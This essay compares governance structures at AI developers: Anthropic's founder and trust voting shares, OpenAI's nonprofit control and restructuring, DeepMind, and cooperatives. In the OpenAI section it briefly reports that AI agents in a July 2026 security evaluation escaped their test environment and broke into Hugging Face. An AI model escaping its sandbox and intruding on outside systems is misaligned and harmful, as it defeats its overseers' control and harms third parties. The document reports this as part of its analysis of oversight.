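The founders hold a majority of the general vote, which elects every director the trust does not choose and decides shareholder proposals and other matters that go to all shareholders. Before the listing, investors who held preferred stock elected one director separately. The general vote now fills that seat, so the founders control it.

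Class N shares let business partners invest in Anthropic without gaining a say in how it is run. Shares that a partner sells to an unaffiliated buyer generally become Class A shares and gain votes. Founders' ten-vote shares usually work the other way, losing votes when sold. The new votes dilute other Class A shareholders but not the founders.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, also compares the arrangement with the New York Times's. The family that controls the newspaper elects about 70% of its directors through a special class of stock, held mostly by a family trust. Anthropic's trust elects most of the board in a similar way, but its trustees do not own the business and are not supposed to gain from its profits. Anthropic told investors that its overall structure has no direct precedent among public companies,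 according to UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*.

Anthropic and its founders sold 1.127 billion Class A shares in the offering at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). The company's fully diluted value of roughly $1.5 trillion, which includes shares it has promised but not yet issued, implies about 18 billion shares. The new investors bought about 6% of the company and perhaps 3% or 4% of the general vote, which cannot change the result when the founders agree.

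### Four people and one share

Class F belongs to Founder LLC, whose members are Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Each has one vote on how to use the share, and a majority normally decides, though some decisions need more votes. So any four of the seven can direct 50.1% of the general vote, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. Benjamin Mann, who has worked at Anthropic since January 2021 and whom people often call a co-founder, isn't a member.

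Class F does not have a fixed number of votes. If all the other shares have *V* votes on a general matter, the single Class F share has

*V* × 50.1 / 49.9.

If Class A had 10 billion votes, Class F would have about 10.04 billion. If Anthropic then issued another billion Class A shares, Class F would have about 11.04 billion, so new shares cannot dilute its vote. Class F usually casts more than 50.1% of the votes in practice, because some shareholders never vote. If holders of a fifth of the Class A votes didn't vote, Class F would cast about 56% of the total.

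The founders can also vote their own Class A shares, and they don't have to vote them the same way as Class F. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, the seven founders each had between 241 million and 245 million Class A shares at the end of September. Those counts include some options and unvested awards and, in Dario Amodei's case, shares that other people let him vote. Together the seven had about 1.7 billion Class A shares, or a little over 9% of the company. Combined with Class F, these shares give them around 55% of the general vote.

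These figures help to explain why the founders chose a fixed percentage. The Information, which reported the plan to give them extra votes before the prospectus became public, noted that their stakes were small for technology founders. With ordinary ten-vote shares, they would have needed just over 9.1% of the equity for a majority, which is almost exactly what they had. They could then have lost control at the next large share issue, or by giving shares to charity, as they have pledged to do with 80% of their equity. If they keep that pledge, they will own about 2% of Anthropic and still have a majority of the general vote.

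Bebchuk and Kastiel's argument against permanent founder control applies especially strongly here. Founders with 2% of the equity would bear only $2 billion of a $100 billion loss. But their small stake also reduces what they would gain by putting profit ahead of the mission. Whether it makes a controlling founder more trustworthy depends on whether a greedy decision or a careless one seems more likely.

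If no instruction wins a majority inside Founder LLC, the Class F vote generally divides in the same proportions as the Class A vote, provided enough members have taken part, according to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, which describes the final prospectus. Suppose the founders split three to three with one abstention, and 60% of the Class A votes support a proposal. The Class F vote then also divides 60 to 40, and the proposal passes. Public shareholders decide the matter in such a deadlock, but they have no way to cause one.

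### Why the founders wanted a majority as well

Anthropic mainly argues that the co-founders understand the mission and will protect it from market pressure. The Straits Times reports that the seven have stayed together since leaving OpenAI in 2020, and contrasts their shared control with Elon Musk's control of SpaceX. Four people have to agree before Class F votes for anything, so one founder's bad judgement is less dangerous than it would be at SpaceX or Meta. But the seven have worked together for years and most of their wealth depends on the same company, so they are less likely to correct one another's mistakes than seven strangers would be.

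The company also wants to make a takeover harder. It told investors that the structure could obstruct an unwanted merger, a tender offer (a bid made directly to shareholders) or a shareholder vote to remove directors. Protection against a takeover matters more for an AI developer than for most companies because a buyer would control its models, and Anthropic has long warned about authoritarians gaining control of AI.

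But the trust already gives considerable protection against a takeover. In Delaware, a merger normally needs the approval of both the board and the shareholders, and four trust directors out of seven could refuse it. A bidder who bought every Class A share directly would still find that the trust elected most of the board. Class F adds a second barrier, which would be useful if the trust were weak or badly advised. It also gives the founders power over matters unrelated to a takeover, including three board seats and the shareholder proposals that outside investors use to criticise management.

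Like SpaceX, Anthropic has "controlled company" status, in its case because the trust elects a majority of directors. According to a Reuters report carried by KSL, Anthropic is using this status to put Daniela Amodei on its nominations and corporate governance committee. Nasdaq would otherwise normally expect that committee to consist of independent directors. The company says most of its directors are independent, as are all members of its audit and pay committees.

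### What the trust and the founders can do to each other

Suppose the trustees come to believe that Dario Amodei is taking unacceptable risks. They cannot dismiss him, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, and they cannot order him to delay a model. They can only act through the directors they elect:

1. The trustees fill any vacancy among the trust's four seats.
2. If those directors do not share their concern, the trustees remove them and elect others.
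3. The four directors vote to overrule or replace the chief executive.

Amodei and the other founders could not use their Class F shares to stop this, because those shares carry no vote in the election of trust directors. This leaves Amodei more exposed to dismissal than Musk, whose own votes protect him. But each step takes time, while decisions about releasing a model can take only days. The trustees also need to learn of the problem. The charter in force before the listing entitled the trust to advance notice of some events, such as the transfer of a sufficiently capable model or of a majority of the shares. Such notice doesn't give the trustees access to the company's safety tests. Outside evaluators could give them better information, but only under a separate arrangement.

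Directors chosen by the trust owe the same duties to Anthropic as other directors and can disagree with the trustees who chose them. The trustees' strongest power over these directors is to replace them, but replacing several prominent directors in order to remove a chief executive would alarm customers, investors and staff. OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman in 2023, but he was reinstated within five days.

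The founders have their own ways to resist. They run the company day to day, and their general majority lets them elect the three remaining directors. The trust's directors and Founder LLC can each veto decisions that require both board and shareholder approval, such as most mergers and charter changes. Most important decisions about AI, such as how much to spend on safety or when to release a model, never reach shareholders. Executives make them under the board's supervision, so the founders influence these decisions more through their jobs than through their votes.

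### Who can overrule or abolish the trust

The trust's independence depends on how easily others can take away its powers. Under the charter in force in early October, converting Class T into ordinary shares required the trust's consent and large majorities of several other classes. loops concluded that any means of overriding the trust must therefore be in the unpublished trust agreement.

Before the listing, a supermajority of Anthropic's investors could terminate the trust, as an academic paper described by Fortune (2026) in June pointed out. The paper still rated Anthropic's structure above OpenAI's, but this is a serious weakness in a body meant to resist investors. The high threshold would have protected the trust from a few angry shareholders but not from nearly all of them, and an expensive decision in favour of safety might have angered that many.

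Mowshowitz's reading of the registration statement implies that the listing changed who can overrule the trust. He reports that the founders and employees can do so together. The employees probably vote on this through Class E, which has no economic rights and carries voting rights only on limited matters. Their approval may also depend on conditions in the trust agreement.

Whether the founders' Class F shares count in a vote to abolish the trust matters more than the exact threshold. If the rule required 85% of all votes and counted Class F as usual, investors holding every other share would have only 49.9% and could not abolish the trust without the founders. The founders would need another 34.9 percentage points, or about 70% of the remaining votes. If the rule excluded Class F, the founders would lose their veto, and outside investors with enough of the other shares could abolish the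 trust.

A power shared by founders and employees protects the trust from investors but weakens it against the company's own leadership. The trust's decisions would be final only if the founders disagreed or the staff refused to support them. OpenAI's employees had no vote in 2023 and had to threaten to leave, but if Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could help their leaders overrule the trust without anyone resigning.

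Employees see more of the technology than the trustees do, and many joined because they cared about safety. A staff vote could be a useful check on founders who wanted to abolish the trust for the wrong reasons. But many employees also own shares or options, and the listing made some of them rich. A decision to hold back a valuable model would cost them money, as it would outside investors. They might also worry about what their managers would think of their vote, especially if it were not secret.

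Anthropic has planned for Class T disappearing or passing to someone who does not share its mission. According to KSL, it told investors that it wanted flexibility if circumstances changed, and its directors would still have to follow its public benefit provisions. Those provisions are much weaker without the trust, because only shareholders can sue over a PBC's failure to balance its public purpose against profit, and the founders would control the general vote.

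### When the founders' share expires

Class F has no expiry date. According to Libnanews, it starts to lapse once there have been fewer than three eligible founders for 90 consecutive days. Anthropic takes the share back without payment 450 days later, so the founders would lose their special vote about 18 months after their number fell to two. Other events, including the dissolution of Founder LLC, can end the special vote sooner.

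This is an event-based sunset, which founders can postpone by staying, because five of the seven must leave before it takes effect. If each founder independently had a 5% chance of leaving each year, the fifth departure would come after about 21 years on average, or about ten years with a 10% chance. Yelp's date-based sunset was set at seven years. A draft of the prospectus also counted the founders' successors, and if the final rules allow replacements, Class F could outlast all seven founders.

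As founders leave, those who remain gain power. The table assumes that each founder has one vote, that no one replaces those who leave, and that a simple majority directs the share.

| Founders left | Votes needed to direct Class F | General vote per founder (%) | Tie that leaves the decision to Class A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 7.2 | None |
| 6 | 4 | 8.4 | 3–3 |
| 5 | 3 | 10.0 | None |
| 4 | 3 | 12.5 | 2–2 |
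| 3 | 2 | 16.7 | None |
| 2 (90 days, then 450) | 2 | 25.1 | 1–1 |
| 1 (90 days, then 450) | 1 | 50.1 | None |

The average does not show the effect of alliances. Dario and Daniela Amodei are brother and sister. They may well disagree, and no rule makes them vote together. If they always voted together, their combined share of the power inside Founder LLC, as measured by the Banzhaf index, would be a third with seven members and half with five. If they were two of the last three members, they would have all of it, since they could outvote the third. This could last as long as the third founder stayed, because three members are enough to keep Class F in existence.

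The founders' total vote remains at 50.1% until it falls to zero, so the last few founders each have more power than any of the seven had at the listing. This might be a reason to end the share earlier. If it lapsed when fewer than five founders remained, at least three would always have to agree on how to use the full vote. The share could also shrink by a seventh of its original percentage with each departure, gradually passing power to the other shareholders.

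Once Class F is gone, Class A shareholders will elect the directors the trust does not choose and decide general matters. The board will also become staggered, with three-year terms, which would slow an investor who bought a majority of Class A. If Class T is still in place, Class A shareholders will never be able to elect a majority of the board.

The trust would then be the strongest body in the company. Mowshowitz expects it to run Anthropic once enough founders have left, so its lack of AI safety expertise would matter more then than it does now. The trustees would still choose their own successors. It is also unclear who could overrule a trust that became complacent or started to serve its own members, if only the departed founders and employees had that power.

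## OpenAI: control by a nonprofit

A nonprofit appoints every director of OpenAI's business, whereas Anthropic's trust elects four of that company's seven directors. In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but within five days it agreed to reinstate him. OpenAI later tried to end the nonprofit's control, met heavy opposition, and settled on a version of that control that two state attorneys general supervise.

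### How a nonprofit controls a business

A nonprofit can control a company much as a person can. The nonprofit's directors choose the company's directors, who appoint the chief executive. Foundations that own industrial firms, such as Novo Nordisk's, control them this way. But nobody owns a nonprofit, so no shareholders can vote out its directors, who owe their duty to its stated purpose. OpenAI's purpose is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. The nonprofit's directors could lawfully turn down a profitable deal, or even let the business fail, if that purpose required it.

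Since no owner watches over these directors, the job falls to state attorneys general. Under the law set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI, that office has primary responsibility for supervising charities in California, making them follow their founding documents and protecting their assets. This includes charities from other states that do business or hold assets in California. OpenAI's nonprofit has its headquarters there but is a Delaware corporation, so it answers to both states. Only voters in these two states elect the officials who enforce its duty to all of humanity. Weiss cites the legal scholars Ofer Eldar and Mark Ørberg, who say this kind of enforcement is often weak because attorneys general have limited resources and seldom act.

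### From laboratory to capped-profit company

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its founders included Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and its backers pledged $1 billion. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) quotes an early email to Musk in which Altman proposed that five people, including the two of them, should decide how to use the technology whenever the right use was not obvious. The nonprofit had no shareholders, but at first its board consisted only of Altman and Musk, which made it smaller than most startup boards.

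Donations could not pay for the computing power that OpenAI came to need. In early 2018 Musk proposed attaching OpenAI to Tesla, his car company. The other leaders refused, and he left. In March 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could raise money from investors and give its staff a financial stake. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary and limited what investors and staff could earn from it. Microsoft, which had no vote on the board, invested $1 billion that year and eventually committed about $13.75 billion, much of it as computing services instead of cash.

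The first investors could receive at most 100 times their investment. If an investor puts in an amount *I* with a cap of *m* times, and the stake would otherwise pay out *P*, the investor receives the smaller of *P* and *mI*. The nonprofit receives anything above *mI*. For an investment of $10 million with a cap of 100 times, the results are as follows.

| Payout without a cap | Investor receives | Nonprofit receives |
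|---|---|---|
| $500 million | $500 million | Nothing |
| $1 billion | $1 billion | Nothing |
| $5 billion | $1 billion | $4 billion |

The cap has no effect until the stake has grown a hundredfold. Later investors reportedly accepted lower caps, and one press report put the cap on Microsoft's first $1 billion at 20 times. By October 2025 Microsoft's whole stake was worth about ten times the money it had committed, so even a cap of 20 times on all that money would not yet have taken effect.

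Weiss doubts that caps restrain investors much. Microsoft could also profit by selling computing power to OpenAI and by building OpenAI's models into its own products, and the cap didn't limit either source of profit. A cap can even discourage investors from supporting a slower, safer strategy. If that strategy would double the company's value but investors were already close to their caps, they would bear the cost of waiting while most of the gain went to the nonprofit.

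### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board had six members: Altman, Brockman, Sutskever and three outside directors, Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outside directors dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the board. They also removed Brockman as chairman, and he resigned as president the same day.

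A majority of OpenAI's board could legally dismiss the chief executive without asking investors, and no shareholder could call a vote to replace the directors. Microsoft learned of Altman's dismissal about a minute before the public did. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for the next board, concluded that the directors had acted within their broad discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

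The board's practical position collapsed over a weekend. By Saturday, investors and employees were pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday the board replaced its interim chief executive, Mira Murati, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming service Twitch. On Monday Microsoft announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI laboratory there. The same day, most of OpenAI's staff signed a letter threatening to join them unless the board reinstated both men and resigned.

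Sources differ on how many employees signed, partly because more kept adding their names. Fan and Nguyen give nearly 670 out of 700, or about 95%. Gioino (2026), in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto*, puts the workforce at 770 and says nearly all threatened to leave.

Microsoft made the threat credible because, according to the letter, it had promised a job to every OpenAI employee who wanted one. Staff could move there together and continue their work with the computing power they needed. Microsoft already had licences to use OpenAI's technology.

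Employees also had a financial reason to act quickly. They were about to sell some of their shares to investors led by the venture capital firm Thrive Capital, at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the sale would fail if the company collapsed. Some investors were considering writing down their holdings to zero.

By Monday evening, the directors could stand by their decision to remove Altman and control an organisation with hardly any staff, while he built similar technology at Microsoft, where the nonprofit had no authority. Or they could take him back and keep the nonprofit in control of a working company, but most of them would have to give up their seats. Weiss's model of an honest controller who gives in to an investor fits this choice well, because even directors who cared only about safety could reasonably have preferred to give in.

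Altman and Brockman returned on 22 November without seats on the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former chairman of Twitter, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him. Staff had named Taylor in their letter as one of two directors they wanted. Altman regained a board seat in March 2024, after the WilmerHale investigation.

### Three explanations of the reversal

One explanation is that the board failed. The employees who signed the letter said the directors were not competent to oversee OpenAI. The directors gave the public only a vague reason, did not prepare Microsoft or the staff, and went through two interim chief executives in three days. WilmerHale attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and found that concerns about product safety or the pace of development had not caused it. Directors with a documented case and the backing of senior executives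 might have kept the support of more staff.

Fan and Nguyen also blame the board's membership. D'Angelo was developing an AI chat platform that they regard as a competitor of OpenAI, though he has described the two as collaborators. Toner and McCauley had ties to effective altruism, a movement that pays close attention to long-term risks, and Fan and Nguyen see these ties as a threat to the directors' independence. Directors of a nonprofit whose purpose was safe AGI should have worried about long-term risks, so the stronger part of the criticism is that several of them thought alike.

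Another explanation is that the structure failed. The board had legal rights over a company whose value lay in people who could resign and computers that belonged to Microsoft. A more skilful board would have faced the same problem. Still, the board's legal powers gave it some leverage in the negotiations. Altman needed the directors' agreement to return, he came back without a board seat, and one of the directors who had dismissed him stayed.

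A more favourable interpretation is that the staff acted as a democratic check. Four directors had made a decision that could have destroyed the organisation, and no voter or shareholder could overrule them, so about 95% of the workforce did. But employees signed an open letter instead of voting by secret ballot, and senior executives were among the first to sign. Staff could back Altman or leave, and had no procedure for hearing the board's case or considering another leader. Many also stood to make a lot of money from the share sale, and the public, whom the nonprofit existed to benefit, had no part in the decision.

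It is also doubtful whether staff could have used the same power against Altman. They would have needed another large company to offer them all jobs, and they would have had to be hard to replace, which may become less true as AI does more of their work. The board probably lost so fast because of its own mistakes, which it could not recover from because it depended on the staff and Microsoft.

### The plan to end the nonprofit's control

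Altman's dismissal and return started OpenAI's effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft*. In October 2024 investors provided $6.6 billion at a valuation of $157 billion, on condition that OpenAI change its structure within two years. If it did not, they could reclaim their money or renegotiate the valuation.

OpenAI published its plan that December. The for-profit business would become a PBC, and the nonprofit would give up control of it in return for shares. The nonprofit would use its wealth for charitable work in health care, education and science. It would have become one of the richest charities in history, but it would have had no power to stop the company from releasing a dangerous model.

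Musk was already suing to block a conversion. In April 2025 a group of AI researchers, legal experts and others, including three Nobel laureates, published an open letter, *Not for Private Gain*, asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop the plan. They thought it would remove most or all of the safeguards that OpenAI had called important to its charitable purpose. In May OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control after all. The business would still become a PBC and remove the caps on profits.

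The attorneys general had considerable leverage even without a court ruling, because a long lawsuit could have made OpenAI miss a deadline set by its investors. Those investors had made $6.6 billion depend on removing the nonprofit's legal rights, which they would have had little reason to do if those rights hardly mattered. This weakens Weiss's argument that profit-seeking investors already had a good deal of informal influence and that critics therefore placed too much importance on formal control.

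### The October 2025 recapitalisation

OpenAI completed its restructuring on 28 October 2025. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company, a stake worth $130 billion according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). Microsoft had 27% (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI completes for-profit restructuring and grants Microsoft a 27% stake*), and employees and other investors held the remaining 47% or so.

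| Period | Who chose the directors of the business | What investors could earn | What the nonprofit could earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2019 | The nonprofit's board | No investors | No business income from a subsidiary |
| 2019–2025 | The nonprofit's board | Returns up to a cap | Everything above the caps |
| December 2024 plan, never adopted | The PBC's shareholders | Returns without a cap | Returns on its shares |
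| Since October 2025 | The Foundation's board | Returns in proportion to their shares | Returns on about 26% of the shares |

The Foundation gave up its claim to all returns above the profit caps in exchange for a 26% share of the company. Suppose that the caps of all investors and employees had added up to $1 trillion (OpenAI never published the real total), and that the nonprofit would have received nothing until everyone reached them. If the company eventually paid out $1 trillion, the nonprofit would have received nothing under the old arrangement but would receive $260 billion under the new one. At about $1.35 trillion, the two would be equal. At $5 trillion, it would have received $4 trillion under the old arrangement but would receive $1.3 trillion under the new one. The Foundation also has a right to more shares if the price rises more than tenfold after 15 years, which would reduce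 this gap. The new terms are better for the nonprofit unless OpenAI becomes one of the most valuable companies ever, which was the outcome the caps were designed for.

The Foundation's control depends on a special class of shares, Class N. To obtain the attorneys general's agreement not to object, OpenAI made a series of commitments, most of which appear in the California memorandum:

- The Foundation's board alone appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
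- The company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell itself or its main assets, or weaken the rights of Class N shares.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and must ignore shareholders' financial interests.
- The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model, even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds.
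- The committee's chair may not sit on the company's board, and within a year at least one more Foundation director must also serve only on the Foundation's board.
- The Foundation must give California's attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control, a new mission or the loss of its right to appoint directors.
- The company must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

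Delaware obtained similar terms, including advance notice of significant governance changes, according to Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments, as Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI’s Nonprofit Era* points out.

The protections have gaps. Directors must consider only the mission on safety and security matters, but OpenAI has not said publicly which decisions that covers. On other matters they must balance the mission against profit, as at any PBC. The Foundation's board can also decide to give up its Class N shares. California's attorney general would have 21 days to examine that decision, using experts paid for by the Foundation, but would have to go to court to stop it.

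It is also unclear whether only the Foundation can remove directors. California's memorandum gives it the "sole" power to appoint them but only "the power" to remove them. JD Supra's *CA and DE AGs Secure Safety and Oversight Commitments* describes both powers as exclusive under Delaware's terms.

New terms with Microsoft made OpenAI somewhat less dependent on the company. Microsoft gave up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's cloud computing, although OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Microsoft's services. According to Fortune (2025), Microsoft kept rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until AGI is verified, whichever comes first. Previously, the nonprofit's board had the power to decide on its own when OpenAI had reached AGI.

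The *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) from Not For Private Gain, the campaigners behind the open letter, called the result contrary to OpenAI's charitable mission but much better than the original plan. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen was harsher. He called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025).

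### One group of people on two boards

Weiss lists eight directors of the Foundation as of February 2026. All except Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, also sat on the company's board. Seven of the eight were therefore judging themselves whenever the Foundation's board considered replacing the company's directors. The seven could also outvote Kolter on whether to keep the Class N shares or reduce his committee's powers, though they would have to notify the attorney general first.

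OpenAI had until late October 2026 to name a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) reported that it had not yet done so. OpenAI had, however, appointed David Vélez and Robin Vince, who both run companies that are OpenAI customers, to both boards. A second separate director would make little difference to the votes, because if one of the eight had left the company's board, six would still have served on both.

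An advantage of overlapping boards is that directors who sit on the company's board see its internal reports, whereas outsiders know mainly what executives choose to tell them. The California memorandum is meant to give Kolter the same benefit by letting him attend the company's board meetings and receive its papers. It also requires directors with two roles to take annual training on their separate duties, and the company's own compliance officer helps provide that training.

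Kolter testified in Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its requests for more information had delayed others, and that nobody had resisted. This answers part of Weissman's criticism. But Kolter did not explain publicly how long the delays lasted or what risks they addressed, so it is difficult to tell whether the committee prevented any harm or only postponed some launches.

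A more severe test came in July 2026, when AI agents in an OpenAI security evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Not For Private Gain notes that OpenAI employees had connected suspicious activity to the evaluation on 27 June but advised that it did not need to be stopped. In September the public still did not know whether anyone had told the committee about these signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee its investigation.

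The committee is made up of part-time directors, and the campaigners found no public evidence that it has its own staff. The Foundation also had no chief executive in September. A power to halt a release is of limited use if the danger arises during internal testing and the committee hears about it afterwards.

Musk's lawsuit did not change OpenAI's structure. Musk, who gave the nonprofit more than $44 million between 2016 and 2020, accused OpenAI of abandoning the charitable mission he had funded. Former directors testified that Altman had misled them, but a federal jury ruled against Musk on 18 May 2026.

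Anthropic filed confidentially to go public on 1 June 2026, ahead of OpenAI, Gioino reported. By September, OpenAI was planning to list in 2027 or sooner, according to press reports. Not For Private Gain wants OpenAI to confirm that the Foundation's Class N rights and the committee's powers will survive a listing. The legal scholar Jesse Fried told Gioino he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to change the agreement if the structure made it difficult to get a good price. The memorandum requires California's written consent before OpenAI can end it.

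### The Ben & Jerry's comparison

*AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, a 2026 paper by Fried and Idan Reiter, compares OpenAI with the ice cream maker. When the consumer goods company Unilever bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000, it accepted independent directors who chose their own successors and could overrule it to protect the brand's social mission. In 2021 the directors announced that Ben & Jerry's would not renew the licence of its Israeli partner. Unilever faced boycotts and lawsuits, several American states sold their pension funds' holdings in it, and its market value fell by more than $20 billion over the following months. In 2022 Unilever overrode the directors and gave the partner permanent rights to sell the ice cream in Israel and the territories it controls. Unilever later separated its whole ice cream business from the rest of the company.

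Fried and Reiter conclude that people appointed to protect a mission can hurt investors and bring about the opposite of what they intend. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where the directors who distrusted Altman lost their seats and he kept his job. Several leading safety researchers left afterwards. Fried thinks the 2025 agreement constrains the Foundation's directors no more than the old structure constrained the board in 2023. He expects little trouble from the current directors, whom he considers close to Altman, but warns that their successors may be different.

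The comparison shows that a dramatic use of formal power can backfire, but not that OpenAI would have been safer if the board had done nothing. Altman might have become just as powerful, and the researchers might have left anyway. The dismissal is also a poor example of guardians defending a safety mission, because WilmerHale found that product safety did not cause it. The Foundation's committee can now take the less drastic step of delaying one model, which threatens nobody's job. Two delays met no resistance, which suggests that narrow powers may be easier to use than broad ones, although neither delay may have hurt the company much.

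Fan and Nguyen propose changing corporate law to require AI startups to have a board committee on AI safety, so that a company could not abolish the committee when it became inconvenient. OpenAI's experience suggests that such a law would also have to ensure that the committee has staff, receives prompt reports of incidents and has no members who sit on the board it is checking.

Weiss is more sceptical of outside guardians in general. A director who knows less than the founders may miss a danger, and one who also distrusts them may block a safe product by wrongly assuming that money has distorted their advice. Kolter's technical knowledge reduces this problem, but he still cannot see as much as the people who build the models. Weiss therefore opposes making structures like OpenAI's a standard for other startups, many of which would also struggle to raise money with such a structure.

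### DeepMind's attempt to leave Google's control

DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, tried to gain independence after Google bought it in 2014. Its founders got Google to promise an ethics board to oversee the use of DeepMind's technology. They then spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure, similar to a nonprofit's, because they believed that no single company should control very powerful AI. Google ended the talks in 2021 without agreeing to this structure.

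DeepMind's leaders had little to bargain with. Google owned the company, supplied its computing power and covered its losses of hundreds of millions of pounds a year. The founders could threaten to resign, but they lacked the shares to outvote Google and had no charity whose rights an attorney general could defend. OpenAI's nonprofit had legal control before large investors arrived, so the investors needed consent from the nonprofit and two states to remove that control. In 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and put Demis Hassabis, one of DeepMind's founders, in charge.

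## How a cooperative divides control

In a cooperative, each member has one vote, so the founders lose control as the membership grows, without a sunset or a trust. At DeepMind, votes came with shares, and Google could refuse the founders because it owned the shares.

### Membership, votes and surplus

The International Cooperative Alliance's *Cooperative identity, values & principles*, the movement's best-known statement of its rules, took its present form in 1995. It lists seven principles: open membership, democratic control, members' economic participation, independence, education, cooperation with other cooperatives and concern for the community. National laws and each cooperative's charter turn these into enforceable rights.

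Under the International Cooperative Alliance's June 2026 draft, *Revised Statement on the Cooperative Identity*, a cooperative with open membership can restrict who joins only if the restrictions are reasonable and related to its purpose. A dairy cooperative, for example, can turn away people who have no cows. According to *Productivity, Capital and Labor in Labor-Managed and Conventional Firms* (Fakhfakh, Pérotin and Gago, 2011), every employee of a French worker cooperative can become a member by buying at least one share. The cooperative may later require members to invest up to 10% of their wages each year.

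A cooperative's members elect its board. In France they also elect the chief executive and can vote senior managers out at any time. This gives them more direct power than the shareholders of a Delaware company, who normally have to replace the board first.

Benveniste (2026), in *Buying Out the Means of Production*, explains how Italian worker cooperatives share their surplus. At least 30% of profits must go into reserves. The cooperative can pay up to 70% to its workers as a "labour dividend", which cannot exceed 30% of anyone's total pay. Suppose 50 members earn €30,000 each and the cooperative makes a profit of €300,000. It puts €90,000 into reserves and can distribute the other €210,000, or €4,200 per member. A member who has invested ten times as much as a colleague gets the same €4,200. Cooperatives can also pay a return on capital, but the law limits the rate to 2.5 percentage points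 above the yield on a type of government-backed savings bond.

The reserves belong to the cooperative as a whole. In France, members who leave generally get back only what they paid for their shares, and nobody can divide the reserves, even if the business closes. Reserves make up most of the wealth that French cooperatives build up. Fakhfakh and colleagues report that in 2006 the average member had about €6,300 in shares, while reserves came to about €28,300 per employee.

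### Workers, customers and suppliers

Cooperatives differ mainly in who their members are.

| Type | Members | Usual basis for sharing surplus | Members' main interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worker | Employees | Hours worked or pay | Good pay and secure jobs |
| Consumer | Customers | Purchases | Low prices and good service |
| Producer | Independent suppliers, such as farmers | Goods delivered | A high price for their goods |
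| Multi-stakeholder | Two or more of these groups, sometimes with funders | Set by the charter | Differs by group |

The staff of a supermarket owned by its customers may have no more say than the staff of any other supermarket.

Multi-stakeholder cooperatives try to solve this by admitting several groups as members. If every member had an equal vote, the largest group would usually win, so the charter can give each group a fixed share of the total vote. French law requires each voting group in one type of multi-stakeholder cooperative to hold between 10% and 50% of the vote. Suppose a charter weights three groups as follows.

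| Group | Members | Group's share of the vote (%) | Vote per member (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers | 50 | 40 | 0.8 |
| Customers | 10,000 | 40 | 0.004 |
| Funders | 5 | 20 | 4 |

One funder has as many votes as five workers or a thousand customers. If each group votes as a bloc, any two can pass a motion, so each group has a third of the power by the Banzhaf index, although the funders have half as many votes as either of the others. In practice, groups often split. Italian worker cooperatives can give outside funders up to a third of the votes, leaving the workers at least two thirds. If the funders have the full third and vote together, and everyone votes, they need just over a quarter of the workers' votes to win.

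### How a founder's vote shrinks

Each member of a cooperative has one vote, so a founder who is one of *n* members has 1/*n* of the vote: 10% with ten members, 1% with a hundred and 0.1% with a thousand. The founder cannot slow this decline by refusing to sell shares or by having the cooperative buy shares back, because votes are not attached to shares. By comparison, the founder with ten-vote shares in the earlier example still had 66% of the vote after four funding rounds.

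A cooperative spreads control as it grows only if it admits new workers as members. If ten founders hire 990 people and admit none of them, each founder still has 10% of the vote, and 99% of the workers have no say. The law can make excluding workers expensive. Uruguayan worker cooperatives lose some tax advantages if they have more than one permanent non-member employee for every five members. A cooperative with 1,000 permanent workers therefore needs at least 834 members to keep those advantages, so each founder would have at most about 0.12% of the vote.

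French law instead reduces members' motive for keeping others out, by requiring cooperatives to share at least a quarter of their profits among all employees, including non-members. In 2006, 58% of employees in French worker cooperatives were members, as were 85% of those who had been there for at least two years. Most non-members were therefore recent recruits rather than a permanent class of workers without votes.

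A founder may still have great influence over colleagues who admire them and keep electing them to the board. But the founder has to win those elections, and other members can organise against the founder.

### Mondragon

Mondragon, in Spain's Basque Country, is the best-known large example of worker control. Five young men started its first factory in 1956 with the encouragement of José María Arizmendiarrieta, a Catholic priest who had founded the local technical school. Mondragon is now a group of about 80 cooperatives in industry, retail, finance and education, with roughly 70,000 workers, not all of whom are members.

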